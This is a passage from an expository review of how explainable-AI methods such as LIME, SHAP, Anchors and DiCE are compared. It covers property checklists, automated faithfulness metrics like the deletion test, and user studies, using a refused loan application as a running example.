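Category entries record a method's type or the type of its output. They can mislead readers when categories overlap but each cell holds only one. Belle and Papantonis label counterfactuals "Local" and LIME "Simplification", but LIME is also local, so a reader looking for local methods would miss it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* avoids this by tagging each method on all four dimensions and allowing several tags on most of them.

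A grade shows how much of a property a method has. The same survey's table of surveys uses a three-step ordinal scale, with a tick, a cross and a third mark for dimensions that a survey partly discusses. Low, medium and high also form an ordinal scale, and they need a rule for where one grade ends and the next begins, because otherwise the grade records only the assessor's impression. For stability, an assessor might run LIME 20 times on the refused application and give a high grade if the same feature comes first at least 19 times. But that count is already a metric, and the grade leaves out most of that information, so the assessor might as well report the count.

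Belle and Papantonis use full sentences in a table that lists the advantages and disadvantages of five types of explanation. Their judgements about ease of understanding appear there. Explanations by simplification, such as rules, are "easy to understand", and visualisations are easier to communicate to people without technical training. Like the railway assessors, Belle and Papantonis left the quality that is hardest to check out of their yes-or-no table. That table covers 13 methods and has no column for comprehensibility, although comprehensibility comes first among their criteria for evaluating explanations. Its columns mostly record how a method works and what it needs.

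### Explainability Fact Sheets

Sokol and Flach compiled a 36-item property checklist, called a fact sheet, from papers that propose explanation methods and papers that propose criteria for judging them. They say they intervened only to group similar ideas that had different names. Each sheet covers one method, so a set of sheets can serve as the columns of a presence table. Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME as an example.

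| Dimension | Items | What it covers | Entries for LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Which tasks, models and data the method works with, and its computing cost | Explains single predictions of any model |
| Operational | 10 | How people use it, who it is for and what they need to know | Readers of explanations for tabular data need to know the field, but not machine learning |
| Usability | 11 | Qualities that matter to the person receiving the explanation | Nobody can personalise the explanations |
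| Safety | 4 | Privacy, misuse, stability and the quality of the underlying prediction | May be unstable |
| Validation | 2 | Tests with users and synthetic tests | Three user studies and three simulated ones |

Sokol and Flach consider all the functional items well defined, and compare them to a checklist an engineer would use to find a suitable method. Some entries can be measurements. For example, an author could report the average time to produce an explanation over 1,000 runs on a single-core processor with 16 GB of memory. Checklists are therefore compatible with metrics, and a good checklist includes them wherever they make sense.

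Several other items apply to the refused loan. Under actionability, Sokol and Flach prefer an explanation based on the applicant's number of active loans to one based on age, since the applicant can pay back a loan. Chronology concerns the order of events. If an applicant has three loans and paying back any one of them would be enough, people find the most recent loan the most natural reason for the refusal. Information leakage matters to the bank because a counterfactual can reveal the exact threshold its model uses. Sokol and Flach suggest giving only the direction of change, such as "slightly more", although an applicant would find that hard to plan around.

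They call coherence, meaning consistency with what the user already believes, "highly subjective", but they still expect explanations to respect basic facts such as the order of numbers. They divide the items into quantitative ones, which someone can measure or settle by a plain statement, and qualitative ones, which may have no single right answer. For the qualitative items they accept either a reasoned discussion or a user study, and they argue that the lack of a correct answer shouldn't count against the fact sheets.

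That defence is reasonable for a discussion, where readers can follow the reasoning and disagree with it. It works less well for a tick, which hides the reasoning. The LIME sheet handles the problem differently. Its entry for coherence is that LIME does not model coherence, meaning that the method takes no account of what the user believes. Anyone can confirm this from the algorithm, but a user would want to know whether the explanations match their beliefs. LIME might well produce exactly the explanation a credit officer expected, and nobody could find that out from the sheet.

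The entry for faithfulness, which Sokol and Flach call soundness, is also only a partial answer. LIME's faithfulness depends on how closely its simple model agrees with the bank's model. Sokol and Flach list three places to measure the error: around the applicant, around the nearest point where the decision would flip, and over the whole data set. They couldn't give figures because the errors differ for every model and data set, so the bank has to measure them itself.

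### What the algorithm promises and what the program does

Sokol and Flach recommend stating whether each entry describes the algorithm in theory, a particular implementation or a mixture. An implementation can lose or fail to use properties that the algorithm has in theory. For example, counterfactuals suit a dialogue in which an applicant asks about one possible change after another, but a given implementation may only print a list.

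For LIME, the gap affects even the simplest entry, whether the method works with any model. In theory it does, but the official implementation fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, so a classifier has to supply probabilities. The bank's model gives the application a score of 0.42, which is similar to a probability. A model that returned only "refuse" would not work with the official implementation, despite the tick in the table.

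The altered copies of the application that LIME makes are less close to the original than a reader might expect. By default, the official program sorts each numerical feature into bins, so that the applicant's income of $38,000 might become "between $30,000 and $45,000", and then draws its copies from all the bins. The copies therefore resemble the bank's customers in general more than this applicant. LIME compensates by giving more weight to the closest copies. The bank's model also requires an actual income rather than a bin, so the program picks a random number from within each bin. This adds another source of randomness, and the explanation may change from one run to the next.

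Sokol and Flach cite studies that found LIME's explanations unstable and not properly local, and believe a list of requirements like theirs could have prevented some of these problems. This is plausible, because a designer who has to fill in an entry for stability must at least think about it. But Sokol and Flach wrote their LIME sheet after those studies appeared, so it isn't evidence that designers using a checklist would have found the faults in advance.

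The sheet records that no study had examined the consistency of LIME's explanations, that nobody had worked out how many altered copies are needed for a stable result, and that LIME ignores how confident the model was in its prediction. Such gaps are easier to notice as empty entries on a standard form than as omissions from a paper introducing a method.

It is less clear who should fill in the sheet. Sokol and Flach think the researchers who design a method and the engineers who implement it are best placed to do so because they know it well, but they also have the most to gain from a flattering sheet. Sokol and Flach propose publishing the sheets on a website where others can contribute and correct them, and where each version stays on record. They admit that an exhaustive sheet takes a lot of time and labour, so filling in all 36 items is not as easy as a screening.

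### Method ID cards

*How to choose an Explainability Method?* accepts the need for a standard document about each method, but objects that the fact sheets mix the properties of a method with the needs of its users. For example, one organisation may want to protect the privacy of its model, another that of the people in its data, and a third that of certain features. A general entry on privacy may be too vague for any of them, but someone would have to rewrite a precise entry for each organisation.

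The paper's solution is an identity card that describes only the method. It has four parts:

- compatibility, which covers the tasks, models and data the method can handle
- the explanation, including what information it provides and in what language
- usage, including whether code is available
- the process that generates the explanation, including steps that a reader couldn't guess from the result

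A data scientist records the needs on a second card after questioning the people concerned. This card covers the business process, the people's role and background, what they want to learn and any constraints. The data scientist then compares the two cards and writes down the reasons for choosing a method. The paper offers no general rule for this comparison, because one property can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties. For instance, the applicant's need for a remedy depends on the form of the explanation, on whether the method can rule out impossible changes and on whether it works with the bank's model.

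Separating the cards makes the method's card easier to reuse. LIME gives each feature a weight in any bank or hospital, but it may not protect privacy in all of them. An entry on privacy could still be useful to both a bank and a hospital if it specifies what might leak. According to the LIME sheet, for example, the weights reveal nothing, but some ways of choosing the bins may reveal characteristics of the data.

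The ID card also leaves the difficult judgement until the data scientist compares the two cards, which is the step with the least guidance. The paper appeared in 2021, while interviews with potential users were still under way and before any test of whether the cards lead to better choices.

### A table for the refused loan

Suppose the bank has to give every refused applicant a reason and a possible remedy, and is considering LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE. All four can explain a single decision, which is essential but doesn't help the bank choose between them, so the table can leave it out. The methods differ on the six properties below. SHAP here means KernelSHAP, and DiCE means the version that Mothilal and colleagues first published.

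| Property | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works with any model that outputs a score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names the inputs that counted against the applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Names a change that would reverse the refusal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lets the bank exclude impossible changes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| Gives the same result on every run by default | No | Yes, with four inputs | No | No |
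| Keeps the model's cut-offs private | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Belle and Papantonis enter "Yes" for whether counterfactuals work with any model, but their row covers the general approach, while this column covers one program, DiCE. DiCE gets "Partly" for naming the inputs because a counterfactual can leave out an important input, as the $48,000 one left out the credit score.

Anchors gets "No" for naming a change because an applicant who falls outside its rule isn't guaranteed acceptance. The bank might still refuse someone who earns $46,000, which is above the rule's $45,000 limit. Anchors also gets "No" for privacy because the rule shown to the applicant includes a score and an income that are together enough for a refusal.

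SHAP can give the same result every time because the loan model has only four inputs. These form 16 possible sets, so a computer can work through all of them. With 30 inputs there would be more than a billion sets, and SHAP would have to estimate the contributions from a sample of them. The entry is also correct only if the bank keeps using the same past applications to calculate its averages.

The bank can now rule out using LIME, SHAP or Anchors alone, because none of them provides a remedy. DiCE does, but it may leave out the main reason, so it isn't enough on its own either. This is useful to know before paying for a trial. The bank could combine DiCE with one of the other three.

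To choose a method to pair with DiCE, the bank might require that two applicants with identical details receive identical reasons. LIME and Anchors fail this test by default. The bank could make LIME repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines its random choices, as Sokol and Flach suggest. But this would only hide the instability, because another seed might have produced a different explanation. The bank would therefore use SHAP for the reason and DiCE for the remedy.

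DiCE still has to work with the bank's model. It would usually suit a neural network, but it would not suit a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, because the forest's output changes in jumps. If the bank uses a random forest, the table shows that it needs a different counterfactual generator. The bank must also accept that a precise remedy will reveal something about its cut-offs.

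The bank ruled out methods that didn't meet its requirements, without counting each method's ticks. It also compared weights, rules and counterfactuals without converting one into another. An assessor could fill in the table's 24 cells using papers, code and a little arithmetic, and other banks could reuse most of the entries.

### What correct entries leave open

Even if all 24 entries are right, they don't show how good the remedies are. DiCE's tick means only that its explanation names a change that would work, but an applicant also wants to know whether they could make that change. Another generator might get the same tick by telling every applicant to triple their income. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, people disagreed about which changes were easy, so even a more detailed table couldn't show every applicant which changes are realistic for them.

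The entries also don't show how well SHAP and DiCE work together, because they describe each method separately. In its letter, the bank would tell the applicant that the credit score hurt the application most, and then recommend a higher income. Both statements are true, but an applicant who read them together could reasonably think that the bank had contradicted itself, though neither would cause that confusion alone.

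Some properties also conflict, and a table can show a conflict without resolving it. Sokol and Flach discuss the trade-off between how accurately an explanation describes the model and how many cases it covers. They cite one group of researchers who would put breadth first and another who think the priority depends on the application. The bank has a similar choice between telling applicants exactly what to change and keeping its cut-off private. Two banks could agree on every cell of the table and still choose differently, because one fears that applicants will game its model and the other fears complaints.

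Finally, the table compares explanation methods only with one another. A method could meet every requirement and still leave applicants no better informed than a plain letter of refusal would. The bank could add the plain letter as a fifth column, but an assessor can't determine from documents whether applicants understand the decision better, which is the entry the bank most needs.

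## The case for automated metrics, and how far the metrics agree

With Sokol and Flach's fact sheet for LIME, the bank still has to measure faithfulness itself. Researchers who favour automated metrics think most comparisons should rely on such measurements. A program can alter an input, rerun the model and record what changes, as often as needed and without asking for opinions. But metrics for the same property often give different results.

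### The argument for measuring

Nauta and colleagues object to presenting explainability as something a method either has or lacks. Of the 312 papers they examined, 33% supported their new method only with examples that looked convincing, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so only about one paper in twenty tested its method with such experts.

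Convincing examples are weak evidence that an explanation method works, because an accurate explanation of a bad model can look wrong. One image model distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An accurate explanation of that model highlights the snow, but an inaccurate one that highlights the animal looks more sensible. Someone who sees only the picture can't tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong. Similarly, a credit officer might reject an explanation that attributes a refusal to the day of the week, even if the bank's model did rely on it.

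People can also accept explanations that have little to do with the model. Adebayo and co-workers, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, showed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. They proposed scrambling the model's internal settings to check whether the explanation changes. If the bank scrambled its model and the letter still gave the same account of the credit score's role, the letter could not depend on what the model had learned. Failing this check is a serious defect, but passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

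The best argument for automated metrics is that faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and the person reading the explanation normally sees only the explanation. Nauta and colleagues add that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test on people. They also argue that user studies may favour simple explanations that match what users already expect.

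Instead of one verdict on explainability, Nauta and colleagues want a profile of 12 properties. They found at least one automated metric for each.

| Property | What it concerns | Example of an automated metric |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the explanation reflects how the model works | Remove the supposedly important inputs and track the output |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Count how often a simple stand-in gives the same output as the model |
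| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Compare explanations for two models that always give the same outputs |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Alter the input slightly and compare |
| Contrastivity | Whether it separates this outcome from others | Compare explanations for different outcomes |
| Covariate complexity | Whether its features make sense to people | Check each feature against concepts that people have labelled |
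| Compactness | How long it is | Count features or rules |
| Composition | How it presents information | Compare generated images with real ones |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty | Compare stated uncertainty with measured errors |
| Context | Whether it suits the user's needs | Add up the difficulty of the changes it suggests |
| Coherence | Whether it fits existing knowledge | Compare it with the explanation an expert would expect |
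| Controllability | Whether the user can influence it | Measure the improvement after user feedback |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, while stability covers both consistency and continuity. Listing the properties separately is useful because they can conflict. For example, a complete account of the bank's model would hardly be compact. However, most papers that calculated scores covered only one or two of the 12 properties. Seventy-three covered exactly one, often coherence, and the husky example shows why coherence is a poor substitute for correctness.

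### Forty-one groups of metrics

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that proposed an automated metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They matched each group to one or more of seven aims: short explanations, plausibility, coverage, faithfulness, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

Eighteen groups fully address faithfulness, 12 address plausibility, two address coverage, two address consistency and one addresses efficiency. Efficiency needs few metrics because researchers can time a method, whereas faithfulness has many because researchers have no generally accepted way to measure it. The counts therefore don't show which properties researchers measure best.

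Dembinsky and colleagues also found that few metrics have a threshold for a good score. If SHAP scored 0.8 for stability, the bank wouldn't know whether that was enough. They suggest comparing each score with that of a random explanation, which at least shows whether a method does better than chance.

Another problem is circularity. Counterfactual generators such as DiCE search for explanations close to the original applicant, so a good closeness score partly shows that the search worked, and is not independent evidence that an applicant would find the suggested change close to their own situation.

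Metrics also don't transfer easily between types of explanation. By the review's count, 25 groups of metrics suit feature attributions, but researchers had applied only two groups to explanations written in ordinary language. Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 groups could be adapted to every type they consider.

In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues sort metrics but leave it to later research to test whether the metrics agree. Agreement matters most for faithfulness, where researchers have the most metrics to choose from.

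### The deletion test

One popular way to measure an explanation's faithfulness is to remove the inputs it ranks highest. If the explanation is right, the model should quickly lose confidence in its decision. In the deletion test, the tester replaces the top-ranked input with a neutral value, records the model's confidence, and repeats this with the next input until none of the original inputs remain. The score is the area under the curve of confidence plotted against inputs replaced. A smaller area is better because it means confidence fell sooner.

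The bank's model gave the applicant 0.42, so its confidence in the refusal was 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. Suppose the tester replaces each input with its average among the bank's customers, and that the inputs' effects simply add up. With four inputs, the area is:

area = (c₀/2 + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄/2) / 4

where c₀ is the confidence at the start and c₁ to c₄ are the confidences after one to four replacements.

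The SHAP attribution ranks the credit score as the main reason for the refusal, followed by income. The loan size and the job come last because they helped the applicant. A misleading explanation ranks the loan size first, then the job, income and the credit score. The table shows the model's confidence in the refusal for both explanations, first with average values as replacements and then with zeros.

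| Inputs replaced | SHAP order, averages | Misleading order, averages | SHAP order, zeros | Misleading order, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

When removed features are replaced with averages, SHAP wins by 0.41 to 0.57, which is the correct result. When they are replaced with zeros, the misleading explanation wins by 0.71 to 0.95. A credit score of zero makes the applicant look like an extremely risky borrower instead of removing information about their credit, so the model predicts refusal with near certainty. A loan amount of $0 has the opposite effect and makes approval very likely.

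Zero is clearly not a neutral credit score, but the right neutral value for part of a photograph is less obvious. Testers commonly use zero, which usually turns a pixel black, but they also use grey, blur and random noise. Replacing inputs with their averages, as in the loan example, is not impartial either. SHAP measures contributions relative to the model's average output, so this test comes close to judging SHAP by its own definition of a missing input.

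Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that the best explanation method can depend on the replacement value even for a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Replacing an input with zero subtracts wᵢxᵢ from the output, so the test favours methods that rank inputs by that product. Adding random noise to an input shifts the output in proportion to wᵢ alone, so the test then favours methods that rank inputs by weight.

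For example, an input with a weight of 5 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.5 to the output, while one with a weight of 1 and a value of 2 contributes 2. If the tester replaces deleted inputs with zeros, a method should rank the input with the smaller weight first, but if the tester replaces them with noise, it should rank the other one first. Both rankings are reasonable, since the first reflects how much each input contributed and the second how sensitive the model is to it. The deletion test's score is called "faithfulness" in both cases, but which ranking scores higher depends on the replacement value.

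Picard and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using a widely used image model. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement value. Researchers could therefore make their own method look better by choosing a suitable value, even without realising it.

The insertion test seems to avoid this. It runs in the opposite direction, starting with an image made entirely of replacement values and restoring the most important pixels first. Across 11 kinds of replacement, its ranking of methods changed much less. But 80% of the insertion score came from steps when the image was very unlike the model's training images, so the test may mostly reward methods that quickly make a strange image look normal. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from more natural images.

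A replacement has to erase information without making the input unnatural. Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements do one at the expense of the other. They improved the trade-off by designing an image for each model that leaves the features in one of its last layers inactive. The model can also be retrained on data without the removed inputs, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. But Nauta and colleagues point out that the test then measures faithfulness to the new model, not to the one that made the decision.

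### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

The deletion test might be an unrepresentative example. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested agreement between metrics on a much larger scale, using a benchmark called LATEC. They applied 20 metrics to 17 methods that produce saliency maps and similar heatmaps. The tests covered photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional scans, and objects represented as point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven metrics measured faithfulness, six measured stability, and three measured complexity, meaning how concise and understandable an explanation is.

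Klein and colleagues ranked all the methods by each metric, then compared the ranks a single method got across the metrics for one property. If the metrics agree, those ranks should be close together. The researchers used Levene's test to check whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would, at a significance level of 10%.

For images, the metrics agreed by this standard in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which all estimate Shapley values. They agreed in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, Input × Gradient, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT. At that significance level, random rankings would pass about 10% of the time, so 27% is better than chance but not by much. The metrics may not have contradicted one another in the other 73% of cases, because Levene's test can miss moderate agreement when there are only a few ranks, and there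 were only three for complexity.

Two of the metrics disagreed widely about Occlusion, a method that covers parts of an image in turn and records how the output changes. In the overall rankings for images, it came 3rd of 17 on Region Perturbation and 15th on Deletion, though both metrics remove parts of the image in order of claimed importance. Readers would judge the method very differently depending on which rank they saw. Changing the model or data set had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

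Agreement between metrics can mean that a method does consistently badly. On images, the 11 faithfulness metrics agreed fairly well that Kernel SHAP was one of the worst methods, ranking it between 8th and 17th, with a median rank of 15th.

Metrics can also agree and still be wrong. LATEC's three complexity metrics gave very similar rankings for images, but Klein and colleagues didn't believe the rankings. The metrics rated methods such as GradCAM as complex, although GradCAM's heatmaps usually highlight one compact region and look simpler than the scattered dots some other methods produce.

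The metrics gave these results because they treat every pixel separately and ignore where it is. Suppose one heatmap marks a square of 100 by 100 pixels around a dog's head, and another marks 500 isolated pixels all over the picture. A person would see the first as one patch and the second as a mess, but a metric that counts important pixels would score the second as far simpler, because it has 500 of them rather than 10,000. Klein and colleagues suspect that counting pixels this way worked better on the tiny images used when the metrics were first presented. They recommend developing new complexity metrics or going back to user studies.

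### Better agreement on documents

More recent results are more encouraging. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) used 17 metrics to compare 13 explanation methods on four models that read documents such as forms, receipts and letters. Some of these models use only the text, while others also use its position on the page or an image of the page. The comparison covered eight data sets and three tasks: classifying documents, labelling the words in them and answering questions about them.

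Saifullah and colleagues removed some of the differences that can make metrics disagree. They added up the scores for small pieces of the input so that nearly every metric worked with whole words and image patches. They also tested candidate values for replacing parts of the input, and for each kind of input they chose the one that disrupted the model least. They reasoned that all the candidates remove information, so any extra disruption from one of them probably comes from making the input unnatural.

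They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two metrics rank the methods in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Metrics compared | Agreement between their rankings |
|---|---|
| Five faithfulness metrics, including Faithfulness Correlation and Sufficiency | Strong |
| Sensitivity-N with other faithfulness metrics | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
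| Monotonicity and Infidelity with other faithfulness metrics | None |
| Three complexity metrics with one another | Moderate, about 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Effective Complexity with the other complexity metrics | Very weak or none |

The two faithfulness metrics that agreed with none of the others, Monotonicity and Infidelity, barely separated the explanation methods. Monotonicity gives each explanation either 0 or 1, and a single small irregularity is enough for a 0, which is what most explanations got. Infidelity gave nearly all methods almost the same score. Saifullah and colleagues concluded that neither metric was suitable for their comparison. This kind of disagreement is easy to fix, because a researcher can spot a metric that gives everything the same score and drop it.

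The agreement among the other five is good evidence that automated metrics can give consistent rankings when researchers control the setup. But this agreement may exaggerate how well the metrics measure faithfulness, because all five replaced parts of the document with the same values. If those values favoured one method, it would probably score well on all five metrics. Occlusion, which ranked best overall, also works by replacing parts of the input with those values. In Picard and colleagues' proof for linear models, Occlusion is one of the methods that score best when the tester uses zeros. The result for documents could have a similar cause, though Occlusion may also be good at explaining these models.

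A metric that works in one setting may not work in another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight image models. Faithfulness Correlation, one of the five metrics that agreed on documents, barely distinguished the methods. Rankings from an older type of image model didn't reliably carry over to transformers, the newer type, but Klein and colleagues had found that rankings usually carried over between models. A bank that replaces its model should therefore repeat the comparison instead of relying on the old scores.

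Nishankar and colleagues also found a fault in the Pointing Game, a popular metric that checks whether the most important pixel in a heatmap falls inside a box drawn around the object. A large box is easy to hit, so a high score doesn't mean that the heatmap located the object accurately. GradCAM and a related method scored highest on many models, but a stricter test using the object's exact outline showed that much of their lead was misleading.

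### Defences of disagreement

Defenders of automated metrics can reply that metrics disagree because they measure different things. Deletion tests whether the model needs the highlighted inputs, and insertion tests whether those inputs are enough. Their results can differ when inputs share information. Suppose the bank's model uses both annual income and monthly salary. Removing one may barely change the decision because the other contains the same information, so neither seems necessary even though either is enough.

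This reply is persuasive when metrics measure different properties, such as brevity and faithfulness, since the shortest explanation need not be the most faithful. It is less persuasive when two metrics are both said to measure faithfulness and use nearly the same procedure, as Region Perturbation and Deletion do. If these two measure different things, then "faithfulness" covers several properties, and researchers should name the one they measured. Otherwise a bank that asks for the most faithful method won't know that the answer depends on which metric was used.

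Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) give an example of more careful reporting in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained two versions of a model to classify brain tumours, using 3,064 scans from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training, and the other was also trained to keep its heatmaps consistent when a scan was flipped or cropped.

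| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra training | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's highest point falls on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | Extra |
| Share of the heatmap on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Extra |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Extra |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary |
| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Tie |

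The extra training clearly moved the heatmaps towards the tumours, but the three faithfulness metrics each gave a different result on whether the explanations had become more faithful. The differences in the insertion and deletion scores were also no larger than the variation between groups of patients. Akter and colleagues therefore claim only that the heatmaps matched the tumours better. They note that earlier researchers had predicted tumour types in this collection without looking at the tumours, so a faithful heatmap might well highlight other regions.

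Limiting the conclusion to what the metric measured prevents many mistakes but makes metrics less useful for choosing a method. The bank wants to know which explanation gives the model's real reasons. "SHAP scored best on deletion with average values" is accurate, but the bank still has to decide whether that test measures the kind of faithfulness it needs.

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed 11 surveys and found that papers often introduce a metric without stating which property it measures or where it is valid. They propose a standard card on which researchers would state the property, the kinds of model and data the metric applies to, its assumptions, and evidence that it works. Researchers would also describe how an explanation method could score well without being better, when the metric fails, and what to do if it disagrees with other metrics.

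An example card, filled in for the deletion test, lists the assumption that the replacement value is meaningful and doesn't break the model. It warns that a method could exploit the test by choosing inputs whose removal makes the image look unnatural, and that the test can fail when inputs are strongly correlated. If deletion and insertion disagree, the card recommends prioritizing deletion when the user needs to know which inputs the model can't do without, as in a safety audit.

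The sample card also shows that a completed form can still be unclear. It says a method that games the test would aim for a high score, but Akter and colleagues, like most users of the metric, count a low area as good. The template has no entry for whether higher or lower scores are better. Gipiškis and Kurasova could easily add one, and anyone comparing two papers would need it.

The card is a property checklist for metrics instead of explanation methods. Someone has to judge which assumptions matter and how serious each weakness is, and a metric's inventors have the same reason to understate its weaknesses as an explanation method's inventors have when they fill in Sokol and Flach's fact sheets. A comparison that uses automated metrics therefore still depends on judgement, although the metrics can move that judgement to a stage where other people can inspect it.

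### Which properties the metrics reach

Automated metrics work best for properties that a computer can measure directly. These include how long a method takes, whether it gives the same result when run twice, how many features it lists, and how much its output changes when an input such as income rises by $100. The tester still has to choose the settings, but can report them so that others can repeat the calculation.

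Faithfulness is harder to measure, but automated metrics are the best available tool for it. Researchers can train a toy model on artificial loan decisions that depend only on credit score. If the model predicts those decisions almost perfectly, an explanation method that doesn't identify credit score is probably a bad one. For its real model, the bank should run several removal tests with different replacement values and be wary of any method whose rank depends on a single test.

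The two large reviews disagree about whether a computer can measure the qualities that matter most to users. Nauta and colleagues say automated metrics exist for all 12 of their properties. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out composition, context and controllability, and describe context as "not measurable through proxies". The evidence favours the narrower list. Among 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues found only three with an automated metric for composition. Those metrics measured how realistic generated images or text were, which doesn't show whether a loan applicant can follow a bar chart.

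No metric in either review measures intuitiveness. The closest ones measure an explanation's length, but LATEC's complexity metrics show that counting parts can be a poor guide to what people find simple. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that scores for brevity and plausibility can't replace assessing whether people find an explanation accessible or helpful.

Metrics come closer to measuring domain-bound explanation. For pictures of birds, a program can check whether each feature in an explanation consistently matches a part that people have labelled, such as a beak or a tail. A bank could do something similar if its credit officers first labelled examples of concepts such as "capacity". It could also compare the model's explanations with those its officers would expect. Once people have supplied the labels and expected explanations, the scoring is automatic. But an explanation that accurately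 gave a strange reason for refusing credit would score badly.

Metrics cover a few parts of user-friendliness. A program can time how long an applicant waits for an explanation and add up the difficulty of the changes that a counterfactual recommends. It can score becoming younger as infinitely difficult, and earning $50,000 more as harder than earning $5,000 more. Applicants have to supply most of the other difficulty scores, and Choudhury and colleagues' participants disagreed about them.

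## The case for measuring explanations through the people who use them

The bank can find out whether refused applicants will understand its letter by giving the letter to some applicants and testing them. No automated metric can measure this. How quickly and accurately the applicants predict decisions on altered applications, without help, would be a reasonable measure of intuitiveness. To measure user-friendliness, the bank could also count how many applicants worked out what to do next and did it.

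Researchers who favour user studies therefore think these qualities can be measured. They accept that the results depend on the reader, so they report who took part. They agree less on what to record. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 77 user studies and counted 30 different qualities that researchers had tried to measure. Forty-six studies covered trust in the AI system and 31 covered understanding of it. Both counts are inflated because the review searched for papers that mentioned trust or understanding. Only 20 studies recorded how well people performed a task.

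### Choosing, rating and doing

| Measure | What the participant does | Example for the loan letter |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Chooses between explanations | Picks the clearer of two letters |
| Questionnaire rating | Scores an explanation or a system | Marks agreement with "I understand this decision" from 1 to 7 |
| Task performance | Does something that has a right answer | Predicts the decision on an altered application, or spots a mistaken refusal |

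Preferences are the easiest data to collect from users. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, showed 455 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which was better. The explanations came from six methods, including LIME, SHAP, Anchors and explanation by example, which shows similar cases from the model's training data. After discarding careless answers, the researchers had 4,970 responses.

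The explanation method participants preferred depended on the type of data. When a model had classified short social media posts as positive or negative, they chose LIME in 70.4% of the comparisons that included it. They preferred explanation by example for images (chosen in 89.6% of its comparisons), audio (70.9%) and heart readings (84.8%).

These figures measure people's preferences rather than their understanding. Participants had no way to check an explanation against the model. A few pictures of other ships can persuade people that "ship" is the right answer, even if the model relied on the water around the ship. The study also left out tabular data, which is what a loan application contains, so the bank can't assume that its applicants would prefer LIME.

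Ratings can miss a difference that shows up when people compare explanations directly. In an experiment on understandable features by Rossberg and colleagues, replacing two laboratory measurements with age and weight in explanations of which patients smoked raised the average rating by only 0.08 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The equivalent change in explanations about telecoms customers raised it by 1.03 points. Participants who saw both versions side by side clearly preferred the understandable features.

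The participants chose the explanation they felt they understood better. Nobody asked them to predict who smoked, so even this clear preference doesn't show that they understood the model better.

### Checking a questionnaire

It is easy to ask people to rate how intuitive an explanation was and average their answers. Before treating the average as a measurement, researchers need to know whether the questionnaire is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores, and valid, meaning that the scores track the quality it is meant to measure.

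One common check on reliability is whether answers to related questions rise and fall together. Researchers often summarise this with Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. If r is 0.5, two questions give an alpha of 0.67 and six give 0.86, because quirks in the answers to single questions partly cancel out. With only one question there is nothing to correlate, so this check is impossible. A high alpha doesn't establish validity, however. Six questions about the politeness of the bank's letter might agree closely with one another and have nothing to do with whether applicants understood it.

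Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire on how well people feel they can predict a system's behaviour. They first asked 20 people what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most brought up predictability without prompting. They asked another 20 what it felt like to be able to predict a system. They then collected 60 possible statements and cut them to six after expert review and interviews that tested how people read the statements. One of the six is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

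Next, 200 people used the questionnaire to rate a system that classified shapes. Their answers fitted a single overall score, and also a structure with three related parts: whether users can predict the system, whether they have seen enough of it, and whether it behaves consistently.

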